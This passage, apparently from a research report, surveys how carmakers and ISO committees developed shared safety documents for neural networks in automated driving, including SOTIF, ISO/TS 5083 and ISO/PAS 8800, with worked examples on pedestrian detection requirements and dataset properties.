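Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator. They added two reusable patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation, so they considered nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. Because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination, they also extended the usual hazard analysis to record what should happen when an instruction is safe.

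The patterns address a hazard that is missing from the lists for perception networks. But Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or adversarial instructions, conflicts in perception, uncertainty and explainability to future work. These topics overlap with Bosch's concerns about brittleness, unreliable uncertainty and incomprehensibility. One of SimLingo's safety goals is that it can process camera information "properly". Developers would have to turn this goal into measurable requirements before they could test it. The new claims depend on this goal. If a passenger tells the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, the model can refuse for the right reason only if it has detected that person.

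## How competing companies have agreed on safety documents, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, competing companies have twice turned a shared worry about automated driving into an ISO document. The engineers responsible for ISO 26262 wrote the SOTIF standard, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. Eleven companies wrote a white paper on automated driving, which became an ISO report and then an ISO specification. Both efforts dealt with neural networks, so they give some idea of how long a common concept for deep learning might take and what companies would leave out.

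### Why SOTIF left ISO 26262

ISO revised ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers realised during the revision that an approach centred on failures needed a complement, and a new group took on the safety of functions that work as intended. The initial plan was to publish the group's work as Part 14 of ISO 26262. Automotive IQ's trade article *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* reports that the scope and complexity of the subject delayed the whole revision so much that the group submitted its work as a separate document. ISO/PAS 21448, the first version of SOTIF, came out on 9 January 2019, weeks after the second edition of ISO 26262.

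Besides the schedule, the definition of functional safety was an obstacle. It leaves out the safety of the intended behaviour, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out, so a Part 14 on SOTIF would have fitted poorly with the other parts, which rely on that definition. The parts ISO added in 2018, on semiconductors and motorcycles, fitted it because a chip or a motorcycle can malfunction in the ordinary sense. Henriksson and colleagues note that SOTIF is also structured differently, around four kinds of situation (known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe) rather than the V-model.

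Because SOTIF was separate from ISO 26262, the group could publish without waiting for that standard's next edition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a Publicly Available Specification, had 54 pages and was aimed at driver assistance, up to Level 2. ISO withdraws such specifications after six years unless they have become full standards, which put some pressure on the group to finish. The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), appeared about three and a half years later. It has 181 pages, covers Levels 1 to 5, and includes an annex on the implications for machine learning.

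Largely the same people who developed ISO 26262 started the separate standard, according to *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019). The split therefore did not come from a dispute between rival groups. Even people who knew ISO 26262 well found it easier to write a new document than to extend the old one.

Any proposal for a new part of ISO 26262 on neural networks faces the same two obstacles, the standard's definition of functional safety and its schedule. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explicitly places the functional insufficiencies of AI components within SOTIF, so they would fit badly into such a part. The definition matters less for rules about labelling or training tools, since a mistake there can count as a systematic fault. The schedule matters just as much, because an unfinished part on a fast-moving subject could again delay all the others.

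### Eleven companies write down what they know

On 2 July 2019, six months after the first SOTIF document, eleven companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*. The carmakers were Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler's American company and Volkswagen, which owns Audi. The others were the suppliers Aptiv and Continental, the chip makers Infineon and Intel, the map company HERE and the Chinese technology company Baidu. The document has 46 authors. No Japanese carmaker took part, and neither did Tesla or Waymo.

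*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) describes itself as a summary of "widely known" methods for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, not as a minimum or maximum guideline. Its copyright notice grants no licence to any company's intellectual property and disclaims any warranty that the content is accurate. In their joint press release (Intel, 2019), the companies call the framework "non-binding". These limits made it easy for the companies to agree, because none of them had to reveal a neural network, give up a patent or promise to follow the advice.

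The content is still fairly specific. The companies' overall aim was a "positive risk balance", which includes causing fewer crashes than the average human driver. They derived twelve principles from this aim, then 13 capabilities, such as perceiving nearby objects and reacting to reduced performance. They assigned the capabilities to elements of a generic architecture and applied it to four example functions:

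| Function | Conditions | Last resort |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam pilot, Level 3 | Up to 60 km/h behind another vehicle, in dry daylight above freezing, typically with no pedestrians | Stop in the lane, braking for vehicles ahead |
| Highway pilot, Level 3 | Up to 130 km/h, day and night, in moderate rain or snow | Stop in the lane |
| Urban pilot, Level 4 | Up to 70 km/h in a city, as part of a fleet | Stop immediately, without collision avoidance |
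| Car park pilot, Level 4 | Up to 10 km/h in certified parking areas | Stop in a safe place and inform an operator |

This is close to a reference concept for a class of function, the strictest of the three meanings of a common concept. Competitors agreed on the conditions, the architecture and the safe states, but they did not decompose the architecture to achieve the required ASIL, the step that ISO 26262 would need next. *Delivering Safety of Automobiles Through Standards* (2022), by the software company eSOL, quotes a passage in which they list this step among the unresolved issues. They also chose a traffic jam pilot for roads that pedestrians rarely use, which avoids the hardest part of the perception problem.

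*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the white paper defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but pursues a positive risk balance, without a clear link between the two. The difference matters for neural networks because a fleet that uses them could cause fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still fail to detect wheelchair users far too often.

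### What they recommended for neural networks

The companies put their advice on DNNs in an appendix. They limited it to supervised learning and left out end-to-end driving. Like Salay and colleagues, they wanted the network to be one software component within a modular system. Their example was a network that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects in camera or lidar data. Developers take such a network through four steps, which produce 22 documents or other results for the safety case.

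| Step | Typical decisions | Results for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Types of object, operating conditions, detection rate | 4, including a labelling specification |
| Specify | Images to collect, design of the network, monitors around it | 9, including a report on labelling quality |
| Develop and evaluate | Loss function, training settings, compression | 6, including a record of each training run |
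| Deploy and monitor | Response to new objects or changed conditions | 3, including monitoring of rare cases |

Some of the advice covers problems that a carmaker might miss when it buys a network. For example, one supplier may label a person on a Segway as a pedestrian, while another labels them as a cyclist. Either choice can work, but a network can perform safely only if its training labels are consistent, so Wood and colleagues ask developers to define the limits of each class. They also warn against classes that are hard to separate, such as "child" and "grown-up person".

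To fit a trained network onto a car's processor, developers may compress it by storing its weights less precisely or removing the less important ones. Wood and colleagues warn that this can considerably change how robust the network is, and recommend tracking the safety measures throughout. An assessor who sees only the test results from before compression is judging a different network from the one in the car. Wood and colleagues also want developers to disclose any transfer learning, in which a network reuses what another one learned, because it can harm safety.

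The appendix sets no numerical requirements. It lists "What is the required detection rate?" as a question for developers without giving an answer. It also doesn't specify how much data is enough, although Wood and colleagues do say that real images should outweigh artificial ones. The companies had agreed on shared methods for any DNN, the second meaning of a common concept, but only as far as a list of topics and documents. Two suppliers could therefore deliver all 22 results for networks of very different quality.

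### From white paper to ISO specification

The companies intended to propose the white paper's next version for international standardisation. ISO published a version 17 months after the white paper, as *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO/TR 4804, 2020). It repeats several sentences of the white paper's introduction almost word for word. eSOL calls it the white paper's "ISO version" and reports that ISO regrouped the twelve principles and slightly changed one of the capabilities. Publishing it quickly was easier because a Technical Report only provides information, so committee members did not have to agree on anything that a company must do.

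The Technical Specification, which can contain requirements, took much longer. ISO registered the project on 11 December 2020, about a week after publishing the report. In March 2023, Simkin expected the specification by the end of that year (*AI and Functional Safety*, 2023), but ISO still had only a draft in November 2024. ISO published ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), in April 2025, and it replaced the report.

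| | White paper | ISO/TR 4804 | ISO/TS 5083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2019 | December 2020 | April 2025 |
| Time since the previous document | | 17 months | 53 months |
| Contains requirements | No | No | Yes |
| Overall aim | Positive risk balance | Positive risk balance and no unreasonable risk | Risk acceptance criteria, with a quantitative risk balance as one example |
| Place of neural networks | Appendix | Informative annex with the same title | Informative annex on AI safety |

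Later versions kept the principles, worked examples and division into design, testing and operation in some form. The aim became more flexible, which probably made it easier for companies with different views of acceptable risk to agree to it. Every version put its material on neural networks at the back. In ISO/TS 5083, the annex on AI is informative, and ISO's rules don't allow informative annexes to contain requirements, so a company can meet every requirement of the document without following that annex.

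ISO/TS 5083 also exempts automated driving systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published. A company that had spent years on an architecture therefore did not have to justify it under the new specification. The exemption helps explain how competitors could agree, but it also means that the specification will take years to affect many cars. ISO started revising it on 1 December 2025, seven months after publication.

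In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, the functional safety engineer David Ward, whose firm led the British delegation, describes the result as an "emerging global consensus" among carmakers, suppliers and regulators. Ward is also advertising his firm's training and consulting on the specification, so he has reason to stress its importance. However, the membership had widened since the white paper. No Japanese carmaker had signed that paper, but Japan's standards body runs the secretariat of the subcommittee responsible for the specification.

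### What publicly funded projects shared

Research consortia examined the technology in more depth than the white paper did, with fewer or less diverse members. Volkswagen led KI Absicherung, a large German consortium whose partners shared a method for building safety arguments. SMILE began with five Swedish partners and led to SMIRK, whose code and safety case are public. Neither consortium had to share a product, so companies could discuss failures in detail without exposing a car they were selling.

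Bosch's list of safety concerns is the clearest example of this research reaching an ISO document. Both KI Absicherung and ISO/PAS 8800 used the list, which was short and did not require companies to accept particular numbers. SMILE influenced other engineers through papers and open code, but its safety case for one simulated car is much harder than Bosch's list to turn into a clause that every company can follow.

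Volkswagen took part in the white paper and led KI Absicherung. A company can evidently use a broad group to agree on vocabulary and a smaller, subsidised one to work on evidence. The handover between them is the weak point, because a research project ends on a fixed date while an ISO committee may need several more years. KI Absicherung ended almost three years before ISO/TS 5083 appeared.

### Reasons to share

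Suppliers have the most obvious interest in common requirements. Six of the eleven companies behind the white paper were suppliers or technology firms. A firm that sells one detection network to several carmakers would rather prepare one set of evidence than one for each customer. Wood and colleagues wanted a framework for all companies, from start-ups to established carmakers and their suppliers. Nobody has published figures on how much money common requirements would save, so the argument is based on how the industry buys its parts.

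Companies also say openly that they cooperate to produce evidence for regulators. Aptiv, which co-wrote the white paper, argues that public trust depends on collaboration between developers, transparency, and agreement on the question "How safe is safe?" In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found that AI rules differ so much between countries that they create extra hurdles for products meant for several markets. They also found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in how they covered data and the whole life cycle. The finding about car standards predates ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, but national rules still differ.

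Liability gives companies reasons both to agree on shared safety documents and to avoid them. After a crash, a manufacturer that followed a recognised standard can argue that it worked according to the state of the art. EU product liability law also lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But shared documents add to that knowledge, so once engineers have published that networks work less well for people who are rare in the training data, a carmaker can hardly claim that nobody could have known. The companies' disclaimers in the white paper, and the reluctance of SMIRK's partners to put their names to its safety case, suggest that lawyers worry about this risk at least as much as they value the defence.

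### Reasons to hold back

Training data, network designs and failure rates are expensive to produce and useful to competitors, so the white paper covers known methods, and its copyright notice protects everything else. ISO has its own procedure for patents, and when it published ISO/TS 5083, it had received no notice of any patent needed to follow the document. Avoiding such patents is easier when a document sets requirements for processes than when it requires a particular monitor or training method.

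Competition law also limits what carmakers can agree on. In July 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. All three had also signed the white paper, which was not part of the case. The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation raised no concerns, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software.

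By analogy, companies could probably agree on how to measure missed pedestrians and on a minimum that every detector must reach. They would be in legal trouble if they also agreed not to advertise or build better detectors. A common concept could therefore include numbers, but it is safer to negotiate them in an open standards committee than among a few carmakers. This may be another reason why the numbers are missing from documents that companies write by themselves.

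Technical differences are harder to settle by negotiation. The 2019 white paper could leave out end-to-end driving because the companies that wrote it mostly planned modular systems. A group that included today's developers of end-to-end models could not leave it out without excluding some members' products. If the group's document covered every design, it would be less specific about each one.

Companies that build and operate the whole system themselves also have less need for common requirements. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its own framework in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The framework covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. It has influenced others, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites it in a proposal for structuring safety arguments. Waymo states its goal as the "absence of unreasonable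 risk", a phrase ISO also uses. Although Waymo has its own method, this common vocabulary makes its safety argument easier to compare with others. Waymo still decides how much risk is reasonable until a regulator steps in.

### How regulation changes the incentives

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations in Geneva adopted the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan led the work. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have safety management processes, document the product's safety, test and validate the product, and manage its safety on the road. The regulation also sets out how authorities audit and evaluate this work. It applies to manufacturers only through national law, and countries that voted for it must start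 the process of adopting it into their law.

China followed in August with a mandatory national standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems but not automated parking. Manufacturers must improve safety assurance over the whole life cycle and use simulation, field tests and road tests. Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

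The duties that China Daily describes apply to the driving system, regardless of its technology. The newspaper reports no separate requirement for neural networks and mentions no ISO standard. A manufacturer that uses a DNN must still convince an authority that the car is safe, so it needs an accepted way to present evidence about the network. Such regulation makes a common concept more useful but does not provide one, and it has this effect only for automated driving. Neither set of rules covers emergency braking in a car that a person drives, and neither does ISO/TS 5083.

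The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in safety components of many products as high-risk and imposes direct duties on their makers, but Article 2 exempts vehicles that fall under EU type-approval law from most of these duties. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for vehicles under that law, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include rules on training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't cite ISO 26262. Other products that meet harmonised European standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but carmakers cannot rely on that presumption for type approval.

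ISO standards can gain legal weight without becoming compulsory. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires assessors of a manufacturer's safety work to be competent in ISO 26262 and SOTIF. A carmaker may choose another method, but it will have to explain that method to an assessor trained in these standards. If regulators required the same competence in AI safety, companies would have a strong reason to agree on what assessors should learn. They would also have a reason to argue over the standard's text, because a design the standard left out would be harder to get approved.

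## ISO/PAS 8800, the first shared specification for AI safety in cars, 2021 to 2026

ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest carmakers and suppliers have come to agreeing on a common safety concept for deep learning. It sets out how a company should specify, train, test and monitor an AI system in a car and argue that the system is safe, but it does not limit how many pedestrians the system may fail to detect.

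ISO registered the project on 10 September 2021 and presented it to the UN's working group on automated vehicles later that month. National standards bodies voted on the final draft between 21 August and 16 October 2024, and ISO published the 172-page *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) on 13 December. Experts from industry and universities in 17 countries wrote it in WG 14, ISO's group for AI safety in road vehicles, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. Simon Burton convenes the group and led the work, according to AcademicJobs' profile *Simon Burton*. He had earlier co-written the study that found unstated claims in a formal argument about boxes around pedestrians.

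A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is easier to approve than a full International Standard. It needs a simple majority of the committee's voting members, whereas a full standard needs two thirds of them and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Companies follow ISO/PAS 8800 voluntarily, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 can't refer to it because it came out six years later. A carmaker can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and a company that claims conformity has to meet the conditions in Clause 5. Under ISO's six-year limit, the PAS would expire in December 2030, but by February 2026 ISO had marked it for revision.

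ISO explains in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too fast. Each company therefore has to build an assurance argument for its own project. The document covers machine learning in general, and its scope excludes the details of specific methods such as DNNs, although DNNs are the main reason the car industry needed it.

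### Why the car industry wrote its own document

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) were already preparing guidance on AI in safety functions for every industry, which they published in January 2024 as the Technical Report ISO/IEC TR 5469. In 2023, Simkin listed it among the general documents and placed PAS 8800 in a separate automotive group with the machine-learning annexes of SOTIF and ISO/TS 5083. PAS 8800 aligns the ideas in those two annexes and adds guidance on requirements, safety analysis and evidence.

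TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes the AI's role, for example whether it makes decisions within a safety function, only helps engineers develop one, or has no influence on safety. The technology class describes how far existing methods can show that the AI is safe. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, engineers can identify other methods that would make up for what the standards lack, but for Class III they can't. A network that triggers emergency braking has the most demanding usage level. Its class depends on whether engineers accept the available evidence about missed pedestrians, so a carmaker can't use the classification to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

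TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements. The three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440 series builds on it with requirements, guidance and examples, also for all industries.

ISO says PAS 8800 is meant to provide "industry-specific guidance". A general document can't specify which clauses of ISO 26262 a carmaker should change for a neural network, and general functional safety standards have no close equivalent of SOTIF. They were also developed around machinery that a separate safety function can usually switch off, whereas a car at speed often has no such simple safe state. The PAS adapts TR 5469's ideas on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, trust in AI development software, and redundancy, but does not use its classes or usage levels. Instead, it applies wherever a safety requirement could fall on AI, whether the AI performs the function or acts as the safety mechanism.

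### The division of work with ISO 26262 and SOTIF

ISO describes the PAS as a tailoring or extension of ISO 26262 and SOTIF. Developers handle an AI system's malfunctions under ISO 26262, adjusted for AI, and its functional insufficiencies under an extended SOTIF. A company can therefore address both kinds of problem in one assurance argument, an option neither older standard offered.

The PAS also covers some AI outside the scope of SOTIF, which applies to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise engine performance.

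Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that the boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 falls within a single product. An AI system contains one or more AI components, and a component may be a trained model or the software that prepares its inputs or processes its outputs. In the pedestrian example, ISO 26262 still applies to the emergency braking system as a whole, the braking logic and the ordinary program that resizes each image. The PAS applies to the AI system and the trained network within it.

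The ballot draft of August 2024 named Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 as the parts whose clauses it tailors or extends, while the published version refers only to the series. Together with the annex headings in the draft, this gives the following picture:

| ISO 26262 | Treatment in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Part 3: hazard analysis, safety goals and ASILs | Kept, because hazard analysis is outside the scope of the PAS |
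| Part 4: system development | Adapted, with guidance for machine learning in Annex C |
| Part 5: hardware | Kept, with no separate tailoring in Annex C |
| Part 6: software | Adapted for machine learning in Annex C, kept for ordinary software |
| Part 8: supporting processes | Extended to AI development frameworks and tools |
| Part 9: ASIL decomposition | Kept, since the draft does not list it among the tailored parts |
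| No equivalent | A life cycle for data sets |

Annex C analyzes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki had done for Part 6 in 2018. Annex F covers how to identify software units within a neural network, a question the Swedish workshops had left open. WG 14 evidently took up the problems that the first assessments raised. But both annexes are only informative, so two companies could draw the boundaries of a software unit differently and both conform.

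### What a developer has to produce

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, described the kind of reasoning that the PAS now uses. The model traces a failure back through a chain of causes, so that developers can look for a countermeasure at each link. Applied to the pedestrian whom the network overlooked at dusk, it might look like this:

| Link | Example | Possible countermeasure |
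|---|---|---|
| Cause | The training images show almost nobody crouching | Collect or simulate more such images |
| Insufficiency | The network has not learned to recognise crouching people | Test each posture separately |
| Triggering condition | Someone crouches beside a parked van at dusk | Restrict when the function operates |
| Error | The network reports no pedestrian | Compare its output with a second sensor |
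| Failure | Nothing compensates for the error, and the car does not brake | Improve the processing that follows the network |

Clauses 7 to 15 of the PAS turn this reasoning into activities, and each clause ends with the work products that developers need to create. In outline, they are:

| Clause | Activity | What the developer produces |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Manage AI safety | A plan that adapts the AI life cycle to the project |
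| 8 | Argue that the AI system is safe | An assurance argument and an evaluation of it |
| 9 | Derive AI safety requirements | Measurable requirements and a defined input space |
| 10 | Choose the technology and architecture | A design, with reasons for the chosen measures |
| 11 | Specify, build and check the data | Data requirements, data sets, safety analyses and check results |
| 12 | Verify and validate | Test plans and results for the model, the AI system and its use in the vehicle |
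| 13 | Analyse safety | A list of possible errors, their causes and the measures against them |
| 14 | Monitor the AI in use | Field data, risk evaluations and new approvals after changes |
| 15 | Check the development tools | Reasons to trust the software used for training |

The life cycle follows the V-model but contains more loops than ISO 26262 does. Requirements still pass down from the vehicle to the AI system, but Skoglund and colleagues point out that they may also have to go back up if developers can't find suitable data, the model does not generalise, or the evidence is too weak. For example, if a supplier can't show that its network finds pedestrians at dusk, the carmaker may have to add a sensor or switch the function off at dusk. Such changes are expected under the PAS, though a reviewer of conventional software might treat them as planning mistakes.

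Developers derive the requirements from what the AI system must do and the safety requirements assigned to it. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four further inputs: the definition of the input space, desired properties such as robustness, the results of safety analyses, and insufficiencies that appear during operation. A weakness found on the road can therefore lead to a requirement for the next version.

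ISO/PAS 8800 gives data its own V-model, from data requirements through design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. Developers have to link every AI safety requirement to a data requirement and back. They also analyse the data set for hazards, as engineers have long done for machinery. One technique uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". A team might ask what would happen if the data contained no pedestrians at night, fewer children than adults, or wrong labels for people on scooters. These rules are a clear advance on Part 6 of ISO 26262, which has none for training images.

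The draft of Annex G lists measures for the architecture, including redundant channels, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and training methods that make a network more robust. It also covers changes that developers make to fit a network onto the car's processor. The measures are suggestions, so developers must explain why the ones they choose suit the project.

Testing starts with the trained model, then covers the complete AI system, and then the vehicle function that uses it. Because people can't check a network by reading it, Skoglund and colleagues recommend adding tests made for AI, such as searching for inputs that make the model fail, adding noise to the inputs, and calculating statistical confidence intervals for the model's performance. When a test fails, the safety analysis has to establish how dangerous the error is and whether its root cause lies in the requirements, the data or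 the model.

Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer continues to collect field data and periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument. If it retrains the network, it must validate and approve the AI system again before release. Yang and Wang map their pedestrian monitor to these duties because its logs link each alarm to a formal requirement and a safety goal. This mapping is their own interpretation, and they do not report that an assessor has accepted it.

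The assurance argument combines the other results. Annex B gives an example structure, which in the ballot draft includes a pattern for supervised learning. The draft also marks where developers must justify their confidence in an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. Besides providing a test report, the developer would therefore have to explain why the test images resemble the roads on which the car will drive.

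### Three steps for the pedestrian braking system

The requirement "report every pedestrian in the vehicle's path early enough to brake" is too vague to test. Burton uses a similar example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", and notes that developers must define what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian can be before the network is no longer required to detect them, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the PAS.

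A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, and another 7 metres if half a second passes between the braking decision and full braking. It must therefore decide to brake before a pedestrian is 19 metres away. Developers might refine the input space to people of any age, posture or clothing, including wheelchair users, who are up to 35 metres ahead and at least 30 per cent visible, in daylight, dusk or rain.

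The team also has to decide whether the input space should include someone who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. The car can't stop in time, but braking would still reduce the speed of the impact. If the team leaves such encounters out, the network's test results will look better, but the team will still have to deal with the hazard elsewhere in the safety concept.

**Setting a measurable requirement.** Burton writes a safety requirement as a contract. For every input *i* that meets the assumptions A, the output of the machine-learning system M must meet the guarantee G:

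A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Nobody can prove this for every possible street scene, so Burton replaces it with a probability. If p(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* on the road, the requirement becomes

Σ p(*i*) over inputs that meet A and G / Σ p(*i*) over inputs that meet A ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest success rate that the company can tolerate.

In the example, the car takes about 1.15 seconds to travel from 35 to 19 metres away, so a camera recording 20 frames a second gives the network 23 chances to detect the pedestrian. If the braking logic needs five detections in a row, the network can miss the first 18 frames and still trigger the brakes in time. But if it misses only frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, it never makes five detections in a row, and the car does not brake in time even though the network detected the pedestrian in 83 per cent of the frames.

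The requirement should therefore cover whole encounters rather than single frames, for example: "In at least 99.9 per cent of encounters within the input space, the network detects the pedestrian in five consecutive frames before the distance falls below 19 metres." To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, or about 4,750 with one failure. Unwanted braking needs its own contract, since each safety goal may require different guarantees.

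**Justifying the test data.** The calculation holds only if the test encounters occur in about the same proportions as on the road. For example, a network might fail in 0.05 per cent of encounters by day and 0.5 per cent at dusk. If nine tenths of the test encounters take place by day and the rest at dusk, the overall failure rate is 0.095 per cent and the network passes. But if three tenths of real encounters happen at dusk, the rate on the road is 0.185 per cent, almost twice the limit. Burton warns that nobody can know the real proportions exactly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

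An average success rate can be correct even when the system does poorly on one kind of input, as SMIRK did with the construction worker. Burton therefore suggests that requirements can also call for errors to be spread evenly across classes of input. To show the same success rate for wheelchair users alone, however, the team would need another 3,000 encounters with them, which would be hard to collect on public roads.

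The PAS provides nine properties for judging data. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, checked how well the publications behind well-known data sets document them. They called the evidence explicit, partial or absent:

| Property | Question about the pedestrian test data | KITTI | nuScenes and Waymo Open Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many labels are wrong? | Partial | Partial |
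| Completeness | Do the data cover every required condition? | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Do the recordings match what was on the road? | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Are the test scenes separate from the training scenes? | Partial | Absent |
| Integrity | Did storage or processing damage the data? | Explicit | Explicit |
| Representativeness | Do the proportions match the intended roads? | Partial | Partial |
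| Temporality | Are the data still up to date? | Absent | Partial |
| Traceability | Can others reconstruct which data the test used? | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Can others check the results? | Explicit | Explicit |

The gaps concern the properties that matter most for the dusk example. A company therefore can't justify its test data just by citing a respected public benchmark. The audit measures documentation rather than the images, so a data set with an "absent" rating may still be good.

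Abbaspour and colleagues also show how easily a data requirement can fail to serve its purpose. One of their examples says that the data must include pedestrians who are no more than 70 per cent hidden. Their checks accept a sample at 70.0 per cent and reject one at 70.1. But a data set in which every pedestrian is fully visible would also pass, even though it would include no one partly hidden behind a parked car. Another example requires 10,000 fully labelled images, but their worked case does not derive that number from a tolerable miss rate. Both requirements are measurable and traceable, as the PAS intends, but meeting them does not show that the data are good enough.

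### ASILs and numerical targets

The PAS leaves hazard analysis to other standards, so an AI element receives its ASIL in the usual way, along with the safety requirement assigned to it. In the example, pedestrian detection inherits ASIL C from the goal of preventing missed braking. The PAS doesn't convert ASIL C into a success rate, so the company would have to set the example's 99.9 per cent itself. ISO 26262 offers little help, because an ASIL determines how rigorously an element must be developed, not what miss rate is tolerable.

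Werling and colleagues see a basic limitation in ISO/PAS 8800. In their reading, it assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and assigned one to the AI component. They argue that ISO 26262 and SOTIF do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 driving, where the driver can't correct the remaining errors. They still build on the PAS, and found that most of their statistical methods work for components with or without machine learning. The missing breakdown would therefore have to be done before the PAS is applied, and a better account of neural networks would not supply it.

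The PAS has subclauses on metrics, thresholds and the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments, and an annex on typical performance metrics. Experts disagree about how far to rely on numbers. In *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2024), Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi consider it practically infeasible to calculate safety risk metrics for networks with many layers, and would instead count correct and incorrect classifications. Burton argues that such counts are usually not enough by themselves, because failures are not spread evenly over the inputs, and wants developers to investigate the causes as well. The dusk example supports Burton, since the test result was misleading even though the counts were correct.

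### How common the concept is

ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to specific vehicle functions, and the document does not provide a reference concept for any one class of function. For example, it contains no shared hazards, safety goals or ASILs for pedestrian braking. The description of Annex B also became more general. The ballot draft called it an example argument for "an AI-based vehicle function", but the published title refers only to "an AI system".

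ISO/PAS 8800 comes much closer to a shared set of requirements and methods. Companies that follow it carry out the same activities, produce comparable documents and judge data by the same nine properties. A supplier can prepare much of this material once and adapt it for several carmakers. Like the 2019 white paper, however, the PAS sets no shared performance threshold.

The PAS best fits the third meaning, a template for the assurance argument. It covers much of the same ground as AMLAS, the University of York's method, but connects the argument to ISO 26262 and SOTIF and has the backing of an international committee. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares standards for automated driving and finds that the PAS gives the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. It also concludes that existing standards together still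 don't fully cover the limitations of DNNs, because those limitations are so varied.

### Applying it to batteries, motorways and voice commands

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish institute RISE chose an AI component that does not use a camera. It uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional monitor, called a safety cage, checks the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. The researchers recommend using the safety cage as the boundary between ISO 26262, which would cover the monitor, and the PAS, which would cover the neural network.

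They then tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. They fixed single bits of an existing model's input values at 0 or 1 and compared its estimates with those from undamaged data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimates and faults in the temperature the smallest, even though fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data the most. The size of an input error was therefore not a reliable guide to its effect on the estimates.

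The experiment shows why developers need to test the model as well as analyse its inputs. It covers only one of the three AI concerns the researchers identified, uses a model trained on six discharge cycles, and sets no limit for an acceptable error. The researchers leave evaluating the monitor's effectiveness to future work. They also acknowledge that if the monitor can't handle every kind of failure, the network itself must still meet some safety requirements, as is the case with missed pedestrians.

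Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm studied a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, a car is on a similar road right beside a motorway. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rated this severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2 under ISO 26262, which gives QM. SOTIF has no exposure rating at this stage and requires a closer look at any hazard that could injure someone and is not generally controllable, so the scenario needed further work under SOTIF.

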